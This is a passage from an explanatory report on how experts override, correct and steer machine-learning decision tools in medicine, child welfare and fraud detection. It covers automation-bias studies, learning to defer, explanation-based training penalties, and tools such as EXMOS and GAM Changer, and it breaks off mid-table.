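Most clinical data on overrides come from medication alerts, which generally apply fixed rules instead of machine learning. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers who checked these decisions against guidelines and patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, when alerts averaged 11 per affected patient.

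A high override rate can be justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined the medical records for 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. If an irrelevant alert counts as a wrong output, *e* is 0.927, and a physician who overrode every alert unread would be right 92.7% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often alerts are wrong, because the study selected medications whose alerts physicians often overrode.

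But overriding every alert also discards the 28 relevant ones. Prescribers in the allergy study overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones.

Physicians sometimes override an alert even though they agree with its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. They gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended" for 33% of overrides and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" for 27.1%. If those physicians did as they said, they kept the drug but followed the advice in about 60% of overrides.

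Prescribers were more selective with alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 of these alerts from 2020 to 2024. Prescribers overrode 37% of them overall, but the rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for the others. This suggests that they used the patient's history to decide when to override.

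### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Override rates don't show whether an expert would notice a wrong output, so researchers have also deliberately given clinicians wrong advice. The main danger is automation bias, which lowers *c*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

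*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they successfully overrode fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

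Training people to use AI critically may not be enough to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output, and all could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

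Everyone in the trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong recommendations than with no advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to calculate *c* and *f*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions without help. They then showed each physician an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and let them revise their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

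The published counts also imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher if they had always accepted it. They successfully overrode 31 of its 92 wrong answers (*c* = 33.7%) but rejected 67 of its 644 right ones (*f* = 10.4%), so the formula gives

$$0.125 \times 0.337 - 0.875 \times 0.104 \approx -0.049$$

This is 4.9 points lower than CORA alone. To match CORA alone at the same *c*, the physicians would have had to reject fewer than 5% of the right answers.

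The physicians were worse at spotting CORA's errors when its citations seemed to support them. When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

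An accurate model limits how often experts adopt its errors, because they see few wrong outputs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an error, though that is one in ten of the model's errors.

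### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study wrong model outputs in real work. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model put a child in the highest risk range for removal from the home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

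The fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, often by treating them as zero, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The staff changed their decisions after they began using the tool, but they did not always follow it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that should not have been marked. They were less successful with scores that were too high, which they noticeably discounted only in the highest range.

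Staff may have responded to the facts of the case without realising that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so newer colleagues might depend on it more.

The recalculated score is only another estimate of risk, but the investigators' findings support the staff's judgement. In the same 11-to-15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with an underestimated score and for 15% of the rest. These outcomes exist only for families that the staff chose to investigate. Most of the errors in the scores were small, so the study can't show how staff would cope with a tool that was often badly wrong.

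### Whether experts improve on the model

The strongest argument for overrides is that experts have information the model lacks. The hotline staff had information from the call, and the prescribers knew whether a patient had taken the painkiller before. But in most experiments on how well people and models perform together, the person is at a disadvantage or has no additional information.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision tasks. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), this result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when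 the AI was stronger.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which they used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked just 30 at each stage.

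Trials with physicians fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

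Most of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician with a written case can't examine the patient, so the physician and the model have the same information about the patient. The trials therefore show that physicians often override badly when they have no extra information. They are weaker evidence about overriding on a ward, where a physician can see, for example, that the patient looks grey.

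Experts sometimes accept wrong outputs because of automation bias, and sometimes reject correct ones because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a model after seeing it err. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that linked time pressure to over-reliance, and the merchant's analysts spent less than a minute on each case when they had the score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured an automation bias rate of about 7%. It found no increase in that rate under time pressure, possibly because there were too few cases to detect one, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

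Liability could make experts more or less willing to override a model. A physician who overrides a correct warning leaves a record of having rejected it, so the physician may feel safer following the model even when that isn't safer for the patient. But people who have to answer for their decisions may check them more carefully, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Studies that use written cases can't settle this, because no patient can come to harm.

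The averages don't give a general reason to remove the override, but they suggest that a department should measure *c* and *f* for its own experts. If the model is accurate, the department could be paying experts to make the final decisions less accurate by overriding it.

### Letting the system choose the expert's cases

One way to reduce bad overrides is to send experts only the cases where they are likely to do better than the model. In learning to defer, developers train a system to either decide a case or pass it to a person, based on how accurate the system and the person are each likely to be. The merchant's review band also divides cases between the model and people, but it does so using only the model's score.

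Let *m* be the model's chance of error on a case and *h* the expert's. Passing the case to the expert reduces the expected number of errors by *m* − *h*. If the expert has time for *K* cases, the system should send the expert the *K* cases with the largest *m* − *h*, leaving out any where it is negative. In this invented example, the expert has time for two of four cases.

| Case | Model's chance of error (*m*) | Expert's chance of error (*h*) | Errors avoided by deferring (*m* − *h*) |
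|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 0.05 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 0.15 |
| C | 45% | 50% | −0.05 |
| D | 2% | 1% | 0.01 |

A system that sent the expert the cases where the model was least certain would choose A and C, which wouldn't reduce the expected number of errors. Learning to defer would choose A and B and avoid 0.20 errors on average. If some errors are more serious than others, the developers can weight each chance of error by how serious the error would be.

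The difficult part is estimating *h*, which requires past decisions by the expert on similar cases. A department may have none for the kinds of cases it has always left to the model. An expert's accuracy can also change, for example when a new type of fraud appears.

Deferral can make experts' judgement more useful by letting them focus their time where it is most likely to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results in experiments where people and AI divided the work. However, they compared different experiments, some of which divided a task into parts instead of sharing out whole cases.

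Deferral also takes away the expert's choice to intervene when they doubt an output. The system instead relies on an estimate of the model's error, which may be wrong. In Allegheny County, a deferral system could have based that estimate on the same faulty inputs. Hotline staff there investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, and they would never have seen those reports if the software had closed them automatically.

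Experts' control therefore depends on what they can do with cases the system doesn't send them. If a fraud analyst can open any transaction and reverse the model's decision, deferral only determines which cases they see first. If they can't, deferral limits their control just as the review band does, and whoever sets *K* decides by how much.

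## Correcting the model through labels and explanations

An override leaves the model unchanged. Later scores change only if the expert's objection reaches the developers and they turn it into something they can train a model on. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of doing this by what the expert comments on and what the developers then change.

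### From a comment to a changed model

An expert can comment on a single case, for example by giving the diagnosis for an X-ray, or on the domain in general, for example by explaining which region of an X-ray matters. The expert doesn't need to know anything about the model to make either kind of comment.

What developers can change follows from how training works. Training looks for the settings that make the model's total error on past cases as small as possible:

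$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, *x* the features of one case and *y* its label. The model's parameters, or settings, are $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the range the developers allow. The loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model is on a case, and $\hat{\theta}$ denotes the settings with the lowest total loss. Developers can change the dataset, the loss function or the range of parameters. Combining these three changes with the two kinds of comment gives six routes, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

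| Comment on | Change to | In a clinic | In a fraud department |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Dataset | A radiologist corrects the diagnosis on an old X-ray, and developers retrain the model | An analyst labels a purchase the model was unsure about, and developers retrain the model |
| One case | Loss function | A radiologist marks part of an X-ray as irrelevant, and developers penalise reliance on it | An investigator estimates what missing a claim would cost, and developers make that error count for more |
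| One case | Parameters | A nurse says that a patient the model missed was confused, and developers add confusion as a feature | A claim handler sees that two claims share a phone number, and developers add a count of shared numbers |
| The domain | Dataset | A radiologist says that rotating an X-ray doesn't change the diagnosis, and developers add rotated copies | An analyst says that all payments to a certain account were fraudulent, and developers label old payments by that rule |
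| The domain | Loss function | A physician says that risk should never fall as troponin rises, and developers penalise models in which it does | A manager wants equal false-alert rates for all nationalities, and developers penalise differences |
| The domain | Parameters | A physician says that age counts for too much, and developers lower its weight | An analyst picks the most sensible of several equally accurate models |

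Developers can often act on the same comment in more than one way. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer who says that one factor usually matters little for predicting whether someone will reoffend. The developers could generate extra data in which the factor is unrelated to reoffending, or add a penalty to the loss function for relying on the factor. In some cases, different methods produce the same parameters.

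Developers normally choose how to apply an expert's comment, so the expert's control depends on how well the developers interpret it. If a physician says "her age shouldn't count here", the developers have to work out whether this applies to one patient or to everyone. Chen and colleagues point out that making this distinction may require more than developers' usual technical work. Some interfaces let experts make certain changes themselves, but labels and comments on explanations usually go through a developer or a program that trains the model.

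### What happens to a corrected label

Labels are the simplest feedback for an expert to give, since deciding a case already produces one. A data scientist can wait for radiologists to see more patients and then add their diagnoses to the dataset. The radiologists spend no extra time, but they label only the cases they happen to see. At the online merchant, experts see mostly purchases with middling scores.

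Labels collected this way also depend on the experts' goals that day. The merchant's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often give them new guidance on their current goal, and that the required review speed might differ on Black Friday. A hurried approval looks the same in the dataset as a careful one.

The alternative is active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases for the expert to label. It looks for cases whose labels are likely to improve the model most. A common method is to pick the cases the model is least certain about. If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability of fraud for case *x*, and *U* is the set of unlabelled cases, the algorithm picks

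$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in U} \left| p(x) - 0.5 \right|$$

Given four purchases with probabilities of 97%, 55%, 30% and 8% (invented), it would ask the analyst about the one at 55%.

Active learning and learning to defer can send different cases to the expert, because active learning aims to improve the model and deferral aims to get today's decisions right. In the earlier deferral example, the model had a 45% chance of error on case C and the expert a 50% chance, so deferral left the case to the model. Active learning by uncertainty would ask the expert to label it first, although that label would be no better than chance.

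Picking uncertain cases also misses the model's confident errors. If the model gives a new type of fraud a probability of 2%, the analyst will probably never review it. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing in some randomly chosen cases.

After the expert labels a case, the developers add it to the dataset, or replace the old label if the case was already there. They then retrain the model, compare the old and new versions on cases kept out of training, and release the new one if it does better. The expert sees no effect from the label until the new version is released.

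Even after retraining, one corrected label may change nothing that the expert would notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the merchant's model sorts purchases into groups and scores each purchase by the share of past purchases in its group that were fraudulent. In one group, 118 of 200 were fraudulent, so every new purchase there scores 590. An analyst approves one of these purchases, and the developers add it to the training data as legitimate. After retraining, the share is 118 of 201, and the next purchase in the group scores 587. The merchant's system still sends that purchase to an analyst, because it automatically approves only scores under 500. The group's score would fall below 500 only after 37 such labels.

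The developers could give the analyst's label the weight of 37 ordinary labels. The next similar purchase would then go through automatically, but so would every other purchase in the group, even if the analyst had been wrong.

A single label matters more when the dataset contains few frauds. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a model that the Dutch insurer Achmea trained on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which only 129 had a fraud label. Ten more confirmed frauds would have increased that number by almost 8%.

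A label also leaves out the expert's reason, so the retrained model may link the label to the wrong feature. When a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, the expert's label only confirms the answer.

### Marking a feature the model should not have used

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, which leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. A model trained on these images could learn to predict disease from the mark. It would be right about nearly every patient at that hospital, so a radiologist who checked its answers would find little to correct. The radiologist would see the error only if an explanation highlighted the corner of the image.

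*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) offers a way to use that observation in training. The expert marks the features that should be irrelevant, and the loss function then includes a penalty for relying on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i}\theta_i^{2}$$

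| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n*, *d*, *k* | The number of the case, of the feature (in an image, a pixel) and of the class (disease or no disease) |
| $y_{nk}$ | 1 if case *n* belongs to class *k*, otherwise 0 |
| $\hat{y}_{nk}$ | The probability the model gives to class *k* for case *n* |
| $x_{nd}$ | The value of feature *d* in case *n* |
| $A_{nd}$ | 1 if the expert marked feature *d* as irrelevant in case *n*, otherwise 0 |
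| $\partial / \partial x_{nd}$ | The gradient, or how fast the quantity after it changes when feature *d* of case *n* changes slightly |
| $\theta_i$ | One of the model's parameters |
| $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ | How much the second and third terms count |

The first term is the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The second is the penalty for wrong reasons. It is zero for features the expert left unmarked and for marked features whose small changes don't affect the output. The third is a standard term that keeps the parameters small.

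*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) explains why the method penalizes the use of irrelevant features instead of rewarding the use of relevant ones. A relevant feature should often have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. The method keeps the marked features in the data and discourages their use without forbidding it. Developers should choose $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms of the loss are of similar size.

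The scanner example can be reduced to two features. Let $x_1$ be +1 if the X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and −1 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be +1 or −1 for the scanner mark. The model weights the two features and converts the sum to a probability of disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}$$

In the training data, every patient with the disease has both the shadow and the mark, and every healthy patient has neither. The radiologist flags $x_2$ as irrelevant in every image. With two classes, the gradient in the penalty is $w_2(1 - 2p)$. The table compares two possible models with invented weights, using $\lambda_1$ = 0.002 and omitting the third term.

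| | Relies mainly on the mark | Relies on the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shadow, $w_1$ | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of the mark, $w_2$ | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of disease with shadow and mark | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Prediction loss per case | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Squared gradient at the mark | 8.36 | 0 |
| Total loss per case | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Probability of disease with shadow but no mark | 11.9% | 98.2% |

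The two models have the same prediction loss, so no label from this hospital can separate them. The penalty nearly doubles the first model's total loss, so training selects the second. For a patient whose X-ray comes from an ordinary scanner, the first model would miss the disease and the second would find it, as the last row shows. The third term of the loss is smaller for the wrong model here, since 1² + 3² is less than 4², so $\lambda_2$ has to stay small.

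In this example, both weights apply to all images, so marking even one X-ray would reduce the scanner mark's influence in all of them. A large image model can respond differently to the same pixel in different images, so the radiologist may have to mark many of them. If the scanner mark is always in the same corner, the developers can copy the radiologist's annotation to the other images.

The model may also replace the marked feature with a related one. If portable scanners produce blurrier images, a model that can't use the mark could use the blur instead. The radiologist would have to notice this in the next round of explanations.

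### Where the method came from, and who has tested it

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) describes a version of this exchange called explanatory debugging. A program sorted messages by topic and showed users which words had led to each prediction. They could add or remove words or change how much a word counted, see the effect at once and then make more changes, a cycle known as interactive machine learning. These users corrected the program faster than people who could only label messages, but they were sorting messages about sport and were not experts making high-stakes decisions.

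Teso and Kersting (2019) combined such corrections with active learning in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. An algorithm picks an unlabelled case and shows the user its predicted label and an explanation. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the parts of the case that should not have counted. The program then makes copies of the case, changing those parts at random but keeping the label.

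In the scanner example, one such copy would show the shadow without the mark and keep the label "disease". The model that relies on the mark would have a prediction loss of 2.13 on that copy, compared with 0.018 for the model that relies on the shadow. Training would again favor the model that relies on the shadow, this time because the dataset changed. The gradient penalty works only with models whose gradients developers can calculate, which excludes the decision trees that many fraud systems use. Changed copies work with any model, but random changes to a transaction record can produce combinations that never occur, such as a new account with a five-year payment history.

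*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) classifies the gradient penalty as a method of explanatory interactive learning and treats the marks as user feedback. But most of the research has tested these methods without domain experts. Teso and Kersting simulated the user's corrections when they measured accuracy. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that, on several datasets, models trained with the penalty learned rules that held for new data even though the training data were ambiguous. It proposes involving people interactively in future work. In a 2022 review of the wider field, Chen and colleagues found that methods for changing the dataset or adding constraints to the loss function seldom included input from non-technical experts.

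Experiments with simulated users measure how much a model can improve when feedback is correct and plentiful, but they can't tell us whether a radiologist would notice the highlighted corner, recognize it as a problem, or take the time to mark it.

### Experts who did not correct the model

Child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county could examine a model's reasoning but showed no sign of trying to correct it. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with them on a tool that explained a risk score from 1 to 20, similar to the one in Allegheny County. The main screen listed how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. Another screen, the sandbox, let screeners change up to four factors and see the new score. In the main experiment, 13 screeners completed 73 case analyses using real descriptions of suspected abuse, with names changed, and artificial data for the factors.

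Zytek and colleagues expected that explanations might help people correct errors in a model's logic, but saw no evidence of this. They suggest several reasons. The screeners had little time, since their teams normally spend five to ten minutes on a case. The screeners also analysed every case themselves and used the score only as an extra warning. They were uneasy about the model and tended to ignore it altogether when they thought it was wrong about a case.

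However, none of the screens had a way to send in a correction, so the study shows that screeners didn't start correcting the model on their own but provides little evidence of what they would have done if asked. Some of their comments would have been usable feedback. One screener objected that missing birth dates for two parents were listed as significantly lowering the risk. Two of the reasons screeners gave for distrusting a score concerned the weight of the factors, and three concerned something important that the model had left out. Developers could respond to complaints about weight with a penalty or a lower weight, and to complaints about omissions with a new feature.

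The objection about time is stronger. Screeners found the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of case analyses but the sandbox in only 16.4%, which suggests that they found little value in experimenting with the model while deciding a case. They did think the sandbox would be useful to supervisors reviewing scores and decisions afterwards. A department could collect corrections during such reviews, when no family or customer is waiting for an answer.

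It could also ask for corrections only when they matter most. If marking a wrong feature took 20 seconds (an invented figure), doing so for every purchase would add 39% to the 51 seconds the merchant's analysts spent on each case, while doing so for one purchase in 20 would add an average of one second per case.

Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022), in *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*, interviewed four case handlers and a case manager at a Swiss insurer who used a model that sorts claims by their written descriptions. All five said they would welcome explanations, but some said they wouldn't have time to use them for every case. One was unconcerned about wrong outputs because claim managers would fix them later. Someone in that position has little reason to correct the model, so it may be better to ask the claim managers for corrections, since they have to deal with its errors.

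The same interviews show that experts will try to influence a tool without being asked. Four of the five were largely unaware of how the model worked and thought it matched keywords, so some put a keyword at the start of each description to help it. Benk and colleagues warn that this could affect the quality of future training data, and that highlighting words as an explanation might strengthen the mistaken belief about keywords.

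Other experts may accept a bad explanation without objecting. Collaris and colleagues showed five fraud experts at Achmea explanations from three techniques, each of which identified different features as important. The experts trusted the explanations and did not question them, even when the researchers prompted them to. They also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. An expert who marks a feature in one such explanation may therefore be correcting something that the other two would not show.

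### Separate factors and fraud patterns

A more basic objection is that fraud often lies in a combination of features, but each mark applies to only one feature. Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica report in *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* that three fraud experts at a European bank wanted to see the effects of several features together.

The models often depend on combinations of features. Achmea's model contained 1.3 million decisions, and Collaris and colleagues found that changing any one feature had no significant effect on its predictions. Telling such a model to ignore one feature might change its predictions very little.

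*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) notes that in money laundering, a large transaction is rarely suspicious by itself but becomes so as part of a pattern, such as "fan-out", in which money from one account spreads to many. In a test with SHAP, the most important features included a transaction's value, its year and the day of the week. Different types of fraud often had overlapping SHAP values, so an investigator may not be able to tell from them which scheme the model has found, if any.

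Suppose a model flags a company that pays 80 employees on the last day of each month. The explanation lists the number of recipients as a reason, but the analyst knows that the payments are payroll. If the analyst marks the number of recipients as irrelevant for all accounts, the model may stop detecting fan-out, in which one account sends money to many others. The matrix *A* lets the analyst mark it as irrelevant for this company alone, but that correction helps with other companies only if the data contain something that distinguishes payroll from laundering, such as regular dates and amounts.

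One response is to give experts explanations that show combinations of conditions. The experts at Achmea preferred a screen that showed the model's reasoning as rules that could each combine several conditions. The bank's experts said rules would help them decide faster whether the model was right or "thinking wrongly". An analyst could reject the rule "many recipients on one day" and propose "many recipients on one day, with no earlier payments to them". Developers could then use the new rule to label old cases or add it as a feature. However, Cirqueira and colleagues had only a mock-up, so the experts were judging a design they had not worked with.

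Written explanations may also help experts see what they disagree with. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money. Analysts first saw charts of SHAP values, which took time to interpret and required them to know how the developers had defined each feature. The developers then added summaries written by a language model. An analyst could read about "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline" instead of seeing a coded feature name and a number.

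Analysts reported that the summaries helped them form a first hypothesis more quickly. This doesn't show that they could correct the model any better, which is a different task from reading a summary. But an analyst who knows that the customer has just sold a car can say what is wrong with the phrase "a sudden spike". If the software links each phrase to the feature behind it, developers can trace the objection to that feature. A summary that combines several features into a story shows how they fit together, but makes it harder to trace an objection to any one of them.

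Experts who can't state a general rule can still compare cases. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a series of questions with fixed choices, such as whether the model should treat two people alike. A fraud department could ask an analyst whether the model should treat the payroll company and a suspected launderer alike. The analyst would say no, and developers could use many such answers to learn which differences matter. This is easier for the analyst than writing a rule, but the developers still need features in which the two accounts differ. Chen and colleagues note that developers already commonly work with experts to add or remove features, and that this may be most useful early in a model's development. When a payroll looks like fan-out, asking analysts which records they check to tell the two apart may therefore help more than having them mark any number of the model's existing features.

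## Changing the training data, the model or the output directly

Feedback on labels and explanations usually changes a model only after a developer has worked out how to use it. Steering tools let experts make the change themselves and see its effect in the same session. Depending on the tool, experts can change the data the model learns from, edit the model's calculations, or adjust its output for the current case. Researchers have tried all three approaches with healthcare experts. Fraud departments use written rules, an older way of steering.

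### Choosing the data the model learns from

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The data came from 768 women and had eight features, including glucose level, blood pressure and age. The researchers chose this dataset for its faults. Most of the women did not have diabetes, and many values were zero, which for blood pressure must mean the measurement is missing or wrong.

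Participants could change the training data in two ways. On the manual screen, they switched features on or off and set upper and lower limits for each one, for example to leave out patients over 80. On the automated screen, they chose from a list of problems, such as extreme values or too few diabetic patients, and the software corrected the ones they picked. After each change, the software retrained the model and showed its new accuracy.

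The first study recruited nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees through the University of Maribor in Slovenia. Of the 70 people in the analysis, 63 were under 30. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from an initial 80%. Each person saw one of three explanation screens. One described the training data and its faults, another listed the model's most important features and main decision rules, and the third showed both.

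| Explanation screen | Participants who raised the accuracy | Manual attempts that beat 80% | Automated attempts that beat 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 75% | 59% |

People who saw both kinds of explanation reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups, although they found the task more demanding. The other two groups did not differ significantly. The paper reports 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, but 59% and 40% correspond to whole numbers of people only if those sizes are swapped, so the comparison between these two groups may contain a reporting error. Questionnaire scores for trust and understanding were similar in all three groups.

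Interviews with 30 other healthcare experts suggest why the list of important features helped so little. The experts had their own views on what matters in diabetes, and a ranking gave them nothing to act on. Descriptions of the data were something they could act on. For example, one participant noticed the many zeros and suspected a fault in the system rather than something unusual about the patients.

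In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) compared manual and automated steering. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online, showed them all both kinds of explanation, and gave half the manual screen and half the automated one. After ten minutes, 84% of the manual group had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the automated group. Manual attempts succeeded 71% of the time and automated ones 51%. The manual group clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often.

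Trust hardly changed in either group. Scores on a test of how the system worked rose significantly in the manual group but not in the automated group. However, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that manual control teaches people more about a model.

Neither study shows that the steered models would do better on new patients. *EXMOS* displayed test accuracy, measured on patients kept out of training. But participants saw this number after every change and kept the version that scored highest, so the test data influenced which version they kept. The 2025 paper doesn't state which data its accuracy came from, and neither paper reports a final check on new patients. Both papers plot the final accuracies, but their text gives only the shares of people and attempts that beat the starting accuracy.

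Luck can make those shares large. Suppose each change to the data alters the model's answer for ten test patients, and each altered answer is as likely to be a new error as a correction (both assumptions are invented). One attempt would then raise the accuracy 38% of the time, and a person who made five independent attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one rise. Participants in the manual group succeeded on far more than 38% of their attempts, so luck probably doesn't explain all of their success. However, their attempts were not independent, because a lucky change carries over into every later attempt that builds on it.

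The instruction to maximise accuracy may also have worked against the automated corrections. In an invented example, a model finds 20 of 35 diabetic patients and wrongly flags 8 of 65 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 77%. A correction for having too few diabetic patients in the data might raise those counts to 27 and 17. Accuracy would fall to 75%, and both studies would record a failed attempt, even though the model would find seven more diabetic patients.

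It is also unclear how much medical knowledge contributed, because a participant could try settings at random and keep whatever raised the number. Neither study included a comparison group without medical training, which would have shown how much that strategy could raise the number on its own.

### Redrawing a risk curve

Many models contain nothing that an expert could sensibly edit by hand. Nobody could review the 1.3 million decisions in Achmea's fraud model one at a time. A generalized additive model (GAM) is easier to edit because it has a separate curve for each feature. To score a patient, the software reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

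$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $x_j$. The left side, called the log odds, rises with *p*. Since the right side is a sum, an expert can change the curve for age without altering what any other feature contributes. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features.

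*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that displays these curves and lets users redraw them. The user selects part of a curve and can then drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it rise throughout. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects.

One of the models they edited predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, based on 14,199 past patients. Its age curve rises from about −0.4 for people in their twenties to 0.5 for people in their nineties. After 100 it drops to roughly the level of patients 30 years younger. Few patients are over 100, so a handful of unusual cases may have caused the drop, or people who live that long may be more resilient. The physician on the team didn't want a hospital to deny care to very old patients on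 so little evidence.

The table shows how the edit works for two patients. All values except the 0.5 are invented. For each patient, the other features and the constant add up to −2.0.

| | Aged 95 | Aged 101, before the edit | Aged 101, after the edit |
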